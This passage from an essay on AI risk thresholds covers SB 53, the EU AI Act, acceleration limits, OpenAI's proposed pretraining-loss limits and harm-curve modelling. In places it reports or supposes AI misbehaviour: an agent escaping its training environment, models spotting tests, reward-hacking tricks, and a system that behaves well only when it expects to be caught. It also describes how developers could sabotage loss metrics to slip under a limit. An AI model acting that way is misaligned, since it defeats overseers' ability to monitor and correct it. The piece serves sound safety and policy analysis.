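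The trouble with CB-2 gives reasons both for and against a rigid rule. A rigid rule would have forced Anthropic to treat Opus 4.7 as far more dangerous than its specialists thought it was. But Anthropic, which stood to lose from that outcome, also interpreted the rule and then rewrote it. A medical board can defend a vague standard more easily because the candidates don't sit on the board. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

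### Lines in law

Legislators have set numerical thresholds. California's SB 53, for example, uses 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage from a single incident. The law's findings explain why the public needs to know how developers manage severe risks, but not why the threshold is 50 people instead of 20 or 500.

The companies set their thresholds for severe harm much higher than SB 53 does. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is at least 40 times SB 53's casualty threshold and 200 times its damage threshold. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and says it addresses SB 53's definition in a separate compliance document. An AI-assisted attack that killed 100 people would be a catastrophe under Californian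 law but could still fall below the level of harm that OpenAI wrote its framework to address.

As Anterola and colleagues note, SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework. It doesn't prohibit models that cross a shared danger threshold. A company with a vague threshold, or none, therefore has less to violate than a company with a precise one. This is a poor incentive, but developers must publish their frameworks, so outsiders can at least see how vague they are.

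The EU AI Act has a more explicit rationale for its threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations. According to its recitals, training computation is one way to approximate a model's capabilities, and the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve. When negotiators agreed on the law in December 2023, the European Commission explained that the threshold would capture the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The number was therefore based partly on how existing models ranked, although it looks like an absolute standard. A developer can try to show that a model above the threshold is an exception, and the Commission can include models below it. SB 53 also uses a computation threshold, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but only to decide which models count as frontier models.

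### How outsiders score the frameworks

In 2025, METR compared the published policies of 12 companies. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting the release of a model, and eight had conditions for halting development. These counts, which Anterola and colleagues report, do not measure how good the thresholds are.

Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, graded 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. One of the most serious gaps was that almost no company had stated a quantitative risk tolerance, meaning how much harm it would accept and with what probability. The researchers calculated that a company could reach 52 per cent by combining the best practices already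 found across the frameworks.

A low score doesn't mean that a company's models are dangerous, since SaferAI graded documents, not safeguards. Credible probabilities are also hard to produce, and a company could raise its grade by publishing a made-up one. But unless a company states how much risk it will tolerate, outsiders can't tell whether "severe scale" means a one in 100 chance of a thousand deaths or a one in a million chance, so they can't judge whether the threshold is in the right place.

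## Limits on general capability and on the speed of AI research

Companies define their thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks by the harm that worries them, but their thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research specify no particular harm. Anterola and colleagues explain why speed is still a concern. If models improve much faster, defences against every kind of misuse may fall behind, and people may understand the newest models less well and lose control of them. Because nothing like this has happened before, Anterola and colleagues consider it impossible for now to model how faster research would lead to harm. Companies have therefore had to decide what speed is worrying without such a model.

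### Twice as fast or five times

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, compared with what the company would expect if AI contributed little to the research. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both the amount of computation they use and the efficiency with which they use it each year, a ninefold increase overall. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress, since progress also depends on things like computing power.

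A model crosses OpenAI's Critical threshold if it causes jumps between generations of models, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't specify how large the speedup must be, only that AI progress be "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

The wording that Anterola and colleagues quote does not explain why the multiples are two and five. Anthropic's text suggests the company fears that a doubling caused by automation could lead to "even greater acceleration" as better models build still better ones. But the speed of research at any one moment is a poor guide to whether it will keep accelerating. Research that was only 20 per cent faster but gaining speed with every new model would be more alarming than research that had settled at twice its old speed.

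Anthropic's multiple of two and OpenAI's multiple of five can produce the same lead over the old trend. A company that works at double its old speed for a year makes two years' progress and ends up 12 months ahead. At five times the old speed, it makes 15 months' progress in three months, which also puts it 12 months ahead. Anterola and colleagues derive this equivalence by taking OpenAI's "several months" to mean three. But a company that worked at three times the old speed for a year would finish two years ahead of the trend, and would pass Anthropic's multiple without reaching OpenAI's.

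OpenAI and Anthropic also use different baselines. OpenAI's is progress in 2024, which people can look up. Anthropic formerly used the average for 2018 to 2024, but now uses a hypothetical world in which AI does little of the research. That baseline won't rise as AI does more of the research, but nobody can observe it.

### Looking for a break in the trend

A company needs a way to measure progress before it can say that progress has doubled. One option is a capability index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a widely used one. Much like item response theory, it uses all the results together to estimate how difficult each test is and how able each model is. Models can therefore be compared without taking all the same tests, and Epoch AI can add harder tests as models master the old ones. The units are arbitrary,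 and Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, which puts the original GPT-4 at about 126.

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from a different selection of tests, and examined the trend in its scores in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's threshold refers to progress in "aggregate capabilities", and the slope of an index, in points per year, is a natural measure of it.

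Anterola and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure that any company could follow. An auditor first fits a line to the company's past scores over a fixed period, which gives a normal rate of progress, *r*<sub>0</sub>. The auditor then takes the company's newest leading model and an earlier one from at least three months before, and calculates

*r* = (*C*<sub>new</sub> − *C*<sub>old</sub>) / (*t*<sub>new</sub> − *t*<sub>old</sub>)

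where *C* is a model's score and *t* its release date. The company has crossed the threshold if *r* / *r*<sub>0</sub> is at least five. The baseline period has to stay fixed because a steady acceleration would otherwise raise the baseline as well, and no model might ever break the trend.

They tried this on Mythos Preview, which scored about 161 on Anthropic's index. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, so the gain was 16 points, or 43.6 points a year. Their baseline was the 16-point gain from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 357 days apart, or 16.4 points a year. The gain to Mythos Preview came at 2.7 times the baseline rate, well short of five.

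Five times the trend is a very high threshold. According to Ivanov, Epoch AI estimates that leading models' scores rise by 16.6 points a year. At five times that rate, they would rise by about 21 points every three months, which is close to the 24-point difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, released 29 months apart.

The choice of baseline years can determine the result, however. Epoch AI found that progress sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024. If 16.6 points a year is the faster rate, the earlier rate was about 8.7, and Mythos Preview's 43.6 would be almost exactly five times as fast. This calculation is rough because it compares one company's index with another organisation's. But Anterola and colleagues leave open whether to use 2024 or the longer period from 2018, and a company would have an incentive to choose the years with the steeper trend.

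Errors in the scores also make the multiple uncertain. Epoch AI's margins for the best models of late 2025 are about three points either way. If Anthropic's scores have independent errors of that size, the 16-point gain could be anywhere from 12 to 20 points, and the multiple could be between about 2.0 and 3.4 even if the baseline were exact. Mythos Preview would still be below five, but its distance from Anthropic's own multiple of two would be much less certain.

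Whether Anthropic's threshold applies then depends on what caused the speed-up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled that year, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Nobody credited AI agents with that speed-up, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025, so the company may have benefited later from the same technique. Epoch AI has found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as others, which makes this explanation plausible. But the finding doesn't rule out a contribution from AI agents, which had become much more useful by late 2025.

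Anthropic holds the evidence that could settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually wide access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Even the people who saw that evidence were unsure how to interpret much of it. Anthropic has begun to publish some figures itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power.

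Anterola and colleagues argue that a sharp acceleration would warrant extra safeguards whatever its cause, since faster progress makes other risks worse. They also acknowledge that their test is backward-looking. Developers built Mythos Preview with the help of earlier models, so any effect it has on research will show up only in the scores of its successors.

Whether progress is "twice as fast" also depends on the scale. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by more hours each year and will eventually exceed any limit on speed set in hours per year, even though its speed measured in doublings is constant. Anterola and colleagues recommend taking logarithms of any score that grows exponentially, which deals with the obvious cases. But the points on a capability index are evenly spaced only under the assumptions of a statistical model. Stretching the top of the scale would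 turn a steady trend into an accelerating one without changing the ranking of AI models.

### A wait between models

A required waiting period avoids some of these problems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation under which a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a "much stronger" model to help build the next one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the aim as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement.

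In an invented example, a company would take 120 days to build a model with its existing tools, or 30 days with its newest model. If it must wait 75 days before using the new model, it can complete 62.5 per cent of the work with the old tools in that time. The new model then finishes the rest in 11 days, for a total of 86. However good the models become, a generation can't take much less than 75 days, so the rule slows a company most when AI is speeding up research most. The wait also gives people time to test the new model before it influences its successor.

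Unlike a cap on capability, this rule doesn't require anyone to know where danger begins, but someone has to define "much stronger". If a developer compares each model only with the one before, it can build a series of slightly stronger models and never have to wait. Comparing each model with the last one that went through a wait would prevent this, but the rule would still need a way to measure strength and a threshold for how large an increase triggers a wait.

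### How badly a model predicts text

The measure OpenAI has proposed for limits comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To score a model, testers give it text that it hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each piece that actually came next. The loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*n*</sub>) / *n*

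where *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability the model gave to the first piece and *n* is the number of pieces. Suppose two models read "The kettle began to boil", and each word after the first counts as one piece.

| Next word | Model A's probability | −ln *p* | Model B's probability | −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kettle | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| began | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| to | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
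| boil | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Average (loss) | | 1.03 | | 0.81 |

Model B has the lower loss because it gave "kettle" and "boil" higher probabilities. Perplexity is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>, which is 2.8 for Model A and 2.3 for Model B. A perplexity of 2.8 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely words. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is why OpenAI calls it log-perplexity.

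Loss also measures compression. A program can store a predictable word in fewer bits than a surprising one, so a model that predicts text well can also compress it well. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor on a very large amount of data. In his view, most other techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence that pretraining creates.

### OpenAI's case for a common limit

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses on 22 November 2026 to support his argument for a shared measure. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37 per cent at 0.99 to 47 per cent at 0.76, and would be about 50 per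 cent at 0.70.

He admits that he doesn't know what the new abilities will be, and says that developers may not yet be testing for them. This uncertainty is the best argument for a limit that isn't tied to a specific harm. A biology test can't reveal a danger that nobody has thought of, but a general measure might show that a model is entering unfamiliar territory. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has also remained useful while models have outgrown many benchmarks.

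Pachocki expects checks on models to become less reliable at the same time. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and the main methods for auditing their behaviour are getting weaker. He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. One possible milestone is a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

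OpenAI could reach his window soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the 13 models in OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Getting from a loss of 0.76 to the window would take about three years at the old rate but five or six months at the new one.

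The window is an extrapolation. OpenAI can match abilities to losses for past models, but *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The mathematical results are one striking case and don't show that something comparable will happen at 0.70. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss produced the recent steep fall. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text taken from its own code.

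Eight days later, Altman and Brockman built on Pachocki's idea by proposing limits that developers could pass only with adequate safeguards. According to Constantin, they call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They want shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. OpenAI says it bore "a real competitive cost" in September, when it stopped training and testing its strongest models because an agent had escaped its closed training environment.

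Their plan combines two different measures. The first, whether people can monitor a model, is criterion-referenced and close to the danger that OpenAI is worried about. The second, loss, involves no comparison with people, so it can't show how far a model exceeds them, which is what the limits are supposed to control. If monitoring still works at a loss of 0.68, a limit of 0.70 would hold developers back unnecessarily, and if monitoring already fails at 0.75, the limit would come too late. Loss could still be useful for deciding when to test the monitors again.

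### The same loss, a much better model

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it: loss misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes; developers can manipulate loss; and the limit would push them towards riskier training.

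His main evidence compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's index. Epoch AI's public scores provide a check.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 (118–131) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 (140–144) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 (144–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 (131–139) |

The check supports him. On both indices o1 is about 15 points ahead of GPT-4o at almost the same loss, and Epoch AI's ranges for the two models don't overlap. (The indices may share some tests, so they aren't fully independent.) GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores about ten points lower. A limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

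These examples come from the period when reasoning models arrived, which is when loss was least informative. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which are not reasoning models, a fall of 0.028 in loss went with a gain of about ten points. Better prediction evidently does help when other things stay roughly equal, but other things changed a great deal. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Loss therefore reflected almost none of OpenAI's progress in that time, though Epoch AI's scores rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 152 for GPT-5.2.

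Kaplan's concern about incentives is harder to test. He thinks that if a law or an agreement limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which is more likely to produce models whose aims differ from what people intended. Such training rewards whatever scores well, including tricks that don't accomplish the task. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This makes his concern credible, but it doesn't show how much more reinforcement learning companies would do because of a limit.

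Alongside loss, he proposes tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He thinks these measures could work together with Amodei's waiting period. For example, an index score for the finished model could help define "much stronger".

### What one limit would mean for two companies

Pachocki wanted a measure that developers could share, but a loss of 0.70 at one company isn't the same as 0.70 at another. Models read text as short pieces called tokens, and companies split text into tokens differently. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's loss per token looks lower.

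Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with −ln *p* summing to 126 over the passage for each. A company that splits the passage into 140 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token. One that splits it into 180 has a loss of 0.70, and reaches the limit with a model that is no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead would give both companies the same figure. In reply to Manheim's objection, OpenAI staff said that such an adjustment wasn't hard and that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal. Manheim accepts that an adjustment is possible, but thinks a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why its rule is unfair to them.

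Loss also depends on the test text. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two companies' losses fell but not the losses themselves. A common limit would need a shared test text that no company had used in training.

Even on a shared text, a company could make its loss look worse than it is. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some of the text a probability of zero, yet it can be as capable as any other model. A less extreme trick would be enough to get under a limit. Suppose a company trains its model to give certain symbols, which make up 2 per cent of the tokens, a probability of one in a million instead of one in two. Each of those tokens would add 13.1 to the total loss, raising the average by 0.26, so a model with a true loss of 0.70 would score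 0.96, almost as badly as GPT-3.5. An auditor who looked at individual tokens would spot this. Kaplan worries about subtler changes to the training or to the format of the test, which would cost a company almost nothing. Manheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks most alternatives are easier to game.

Even if companies complied honestly, their models would keep getting more capable under the limit. Ivanov estimated how fast open-weight models improve at the same perplexity, using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the perplexity of each model's pretrained base in a way that doesn't depend on how it splits text, then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its perplexity and release date. At fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half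 the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. At 6.9 points a year, models that obeyed the limit would score about 21 points higher three years after it took effect, which is nearly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Ivanov concludes that if his result applies to the leading closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies under a limit would probably put more work into other ways of improving models, so the real slowdown would be smaller. He thinks halving the speed may still be better than doing nothing. His figures also suggest that Kaplan's comparison covered an unusual period. GPT-4o and o1 came out seven months apart, and a gain of 14 points in that time is more than three times the yearly rate that Ivanov found after reasoning models became common.

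Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, objects to any limit on model capability because researchers would keep finding better training methods under the limit. A company that later abandoned it, or a rival that stole the company's methods, could then make a sudden leap in capability. He also doubts that anyone will soon know how to show that continuing is safe. He would rather cap computing power or delay the use of new models, which is close to what Amodei proposes. Manheim would start by stopping all training until developers had agreed on rules.

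A cap on the computation used to train a single model would also become less restrictive over time. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, which puts them below California's threshold for frontier models. Many took far fewer. Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource in AI research, which is a reason to cap a company's total supply instead. Researchers need computing power to discover better training methods, so a cap on the total would slow that work, while a cap on each model would not.

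## When a cutoff would mark a real change in harm

Limits on computing power or pretraining loss, like thresholds for weapons skills, depend on an argument that developers rarely write out in full. It has four premises:

1. The test measures the ability that people are worried about.
2. Lack of that ability is what holds the harm back.
3. Harm rises sharply near the cutoff.
4. The way people release, use and defend against the model doesn't cancel the rise.

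If all four are true, a model that crosses the cutoff is much more dangerous than one that falls just short. If one is false, the difference in danger may be small, although both models could still be dangerous.

### Does the test measure the ability?

Good test results don't always carry over to real work. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate when its developer validated it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

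Tests of AI agents may mislead in the same way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that agents struggled where they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information themselves. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Most serious crimes are also open-ended, since the attacker gets no score after each attempt.

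A test can support a cutoff without reproducing real-world conditions. If every model did half as well in the real world as on the test, testers could adjust the cutoff to account for that. The cutoff becomes less reliable when the gap between test and real-world performance differs between models, for example because one developer trained its model on tasks that resemble the test.

### What holds the harm back

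To estimate harm from misuse, Anterola and colleagues start with a simple formula for each route that an attack could take:

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average damage from a success. Adding up the routes gives the total, and the model's contribution is the total with the model minus the total without it. In an invented example, attackers make 100 attempts a year, 1 per cent succeed, and each success does 50 units of damage, so expected harm is 50 units. A model that doubles the attempts and triples the success rate raises it to 300. Two moderate changes have multiplied harm by six.

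The chance of success often depends on several stages that must all go well, and one very difficult stage can cancel out gains everywhere else. Imagine an attack with five stages. Attackers have a 0.9 chance of getting through each of four stages but only a 0.02 chance at the fifth. Their overall chance is

0.9<sup>4</sup> × 0.02 ≈ 0.013

A model that made the four easier stages certain would raise the overall chance of success only to 0.02. A model that gave no help with those stages but raised the chance at the fifth to 0.5 would bring the overall chance to 0.33, 25 times the original figure. A benchmark that covered only the four easier stages would rank the first model above the second, even though the second raises the overall chance far more.

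Attackers may find a way round a bottleneck, however. Anterola and colleagues use a different formula where either of two methods is enough. If the methods work independently with chances *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)

If attackers had a second way through the fifth stage with a 0.3 chance of working, their chance at that stage would rise from 0.02 to 0.31, and their overall chance to 0.21. A developer that relies on a bottleneck therefore has to look for other ways attackers could get past it, such as hiring someone. It also has to consider whether help with the easier stages would lead more people to try. If ten times as many did, expected harm would rise at least tenfold even with the bottleneck in place.

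### Three shapes of harm curve

A harm curve plots expected harm against measured capability. If the curve rises by about the same amount with every point, a cutoff at 70 is no more meaningful than one at 69 or 71. On an S-shaped curve, harm barely changes at low scores, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off once something other than the model's ability limits it. A cutoff is most useful just before the steep part. On a stepped curve, harm jumps at a single score, so a cutoff immediately below that score separates two quite different levels of expected harm.

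Each would-be attacker may need a certain minimum of help, below which the model is useless to them. Because that minimum varies from person to person, the number of attackers the model helps can follow an S-shaped curve as the model improves. Deaths among Trevan's animals rose gradually with the dose because the lethal dose also varied from animal to animal.

Measurement error also makes expected harm rise gradually with the test score, even when harm jumps at a particular level of ability. Suppose the jump comes at a true ability of 70 and the test has a standard error of five points. If the test is the only evidence, a model that scores 65 has about a 16 per cent chance of having a true ability above 70, one that scores 70 has a 50 per cent chance, and one that scores 75 has an 84 per cent chance. A developer that wanted no more than a 16 per cent chance that a model scoring below the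 cutoff was above the jump would have to set the cutoff at 65.

The shape of the curve relating harm to test scores also depends on the test's scale, so it is more useful for a developer to know how much harm rises from one model to the next. If the rise is spread over five generations of models, people can watch for early damage and respond, but if it happens in one, they may see no warning signs in the last safe model.

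### How small gains add up to a large one

Sharp rises can be real, and the simplest cause is a long chain of steps. If an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, each with an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of completing the attack is *p*<sup>10</sup>.

| Success at each step | Chance of completing ten steps | Steps completed with even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 7 |
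| 0.95 | 0.60 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 69 |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is about ln *s* / ln *p*. Raising *p* from 0.95 to 0.99 looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete a chain about five times as long.

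The chain of steps explains why harm might rise steeply over a fairly narrow range of ability, but no point within that range is a natural cutoff. For example, a model with a per-step success rate of 0.92 would complete the attack 43 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent at 0.90.

Real models behave less simply than this. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then had them keep a running total as words came up. Almost all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, answering without written reasoning, were near-perfect on the first step, but within 15 steps even the best was getting fewer than half of its totals right, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reasoned first did not have this problem, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps.

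*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. If so, the length of task it can complete 80 per cent of the time (its 80 per cent horizon) would be about a third of the length it can complete half the time. METR's early results were close to that ratio, but it fits poorly for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80 per cent horizon METR first put at about a fourteenth of its 50 per cent horizon.

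Ord has since concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao also found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Measuring each stage of an attack separately and multiplying the success rates could therefore overestimate a model's chance of completing the whole attack.

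Multiplying per-step success rates can also underestimate the chance of completing a task, because agents can notice and correct mistakes. If an attacker could retry each failed step once, and the attempts were independent, a per-step success rate of 0.80 would become 0.96, and the chance of completing ten steps would rise from 0.11 to 0.66. With retries, the steep rise in the chance of completing the task therefore occurs in less capable models.

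### When the jump comes from the scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) used the word "emergent" for abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and said that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. Researchers have argued about sudden jumps in AI ability since then. If dangerous abilities arrived in this way, a developer might cross a threshold without warning.

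*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring produced the jumps. Suppose a model must write a ten-digit answer and gets a point only if every digit is right. As its accuracy on each digit rises from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.99, its score rises from 0.11 to 0.35 to 0.90, as in the table above. If the tester counts wrong digits instead, the average falls from 2 to 1 to 0.1, and the improvement looks gradual.

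Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic problems with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The jumps disappeared when they gave partial credit, and testing with more questions showed that even the smaller models were occasionally right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for near misses. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing equally strict rules.

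Later work has supported part of this argument. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on multi-step problems. Scores stayed near zero until training used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, then rose sharply. But results from the smaller models correctly predicted the larger models' accuracy on every step except the last, which in one set of problems was simple division. The most likely explanation is that errors accumulated from step to step.

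Other jumps in ability have remained after a change of scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. On four sets, which covered exams and mathematics, models did no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, a figure that isn't comparable with OpenAI's losses. For the two sets of exam questions, the pattern remained when the researchers measured the probability that a model gave to the right answer. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers repeatedly trained models to add numbers, changing only the random starting point. The results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, so two models of the same size can end up with very different abilities by luck.

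The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside models during training.

An all-or-nothing score is sometimes the right measure of harm. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that a sum with one wrong digit can earn a good partial score and still be wrong by 7,000. Similarly, an attack that fails at its ninth step may do no damage, so the all-or-nothing score follows the harm more closely. The partial score is better for forecasting, because it improves while the all-or-nothing score is still near zero. A developer that tracks both can foresee a steep rise in completed attacks that it might otherwise miss until the rise had begun.

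### What happens after release

A steep rise in a model's capabilities may not lead to a steep rise in harm. Anterola and colleagues multiply the estimated harm by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is one if the public can use the model through the developer's servers, less than one if access is restricted, and potentially more than one if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. If public access would add 100 units of expected harm a year and restrictions prevent 95 per cent of it, the restricted model adds five units.

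The premise about deployment should concern the harm that would occur without safeguards. Safeguards remove most of the harm, but this doesn't make the cutoff unnecessary, because a developer may impose them only when a model has crossed it.

More broadly, Kapoor and colleagues doubt that capability alone determines what happens, because they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They don't treat such bottlenecks as permanent and would look for ways to make trials faster.

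Most of these delays do not affect criminals. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. A lone offender can start using a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may take months to update its software. Slow organisations therefore delay the benefits of AI but can make some of its harms worse.

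Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence. If they are right, the harm curve moves as defences change. A score that was alarming before banks and software companies prepared for such capable models might be tolerable two years later, so a developer would need to revisit the cutoff even if the test and the model stayed the same.

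### "Superhuman" in three hard cases

A chess engine can beat every human player, and the matches and ratings that show this do measure chess ability. Apart from helping people cheat at chess, the engine is harmless, because a lack of chess skill doesn't stop anyone from causing serious harm. A higher rating therefore doesn't make it more dangerous. A general system that learned to beat everyone at chess might become more dangerous if the same improvement made it better at planning attacks, but then the test should measure attack planning.

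Mass fraud is the opposite case, because a mediocre system could do enormous damage. A skilled swindler might approach 1,000 people a year and deceive one in 100, for ten victims. An AI system that deceived only one in 1,000 but approached a million people a year would have 1,000 victims. That is 100 times as many, but no cutoff based on outperforming people at persuasion would apply to the system, because it is ten times worse at persuasion than the swindler.

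Cost would be a better basis for a cutoff here. If one approach in 1,000 succeeds and a success brings in $500, each approach earns 50 cents on average. The fraud loses money if each approach costs a dollar, but is very profitable if it costs ten cents. Harm could therefore rise abruptly when the cost falls below 50 cents, even though the system is no more persuasive than before. Jackson and colleagues describe such a threshold in Meta's safety framework, for a system that can run entire scams for "significantly less than the cost of services on the black market". In practice, the rise would be less abrupt because fraudsters have different costs, and the difficulty of moving stolen money could become the new bottleneck.

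A cutoff at human level is easiest to justify when people can no longer check a system's work. Suppose a system makes one harmful mistake in every 1,000 tasks, and reviewers catch 99 per cent of them. One task in 100,000 then does harm. If the work becomes so difficult that reviewers catch only half of the mistakes, one task in 2,000 does harm, which is 50 times as many, even though the system is as reliable as before. The harm would increase further if the system behaved well only when it expected to be caught, because it would then also misbehave more often.

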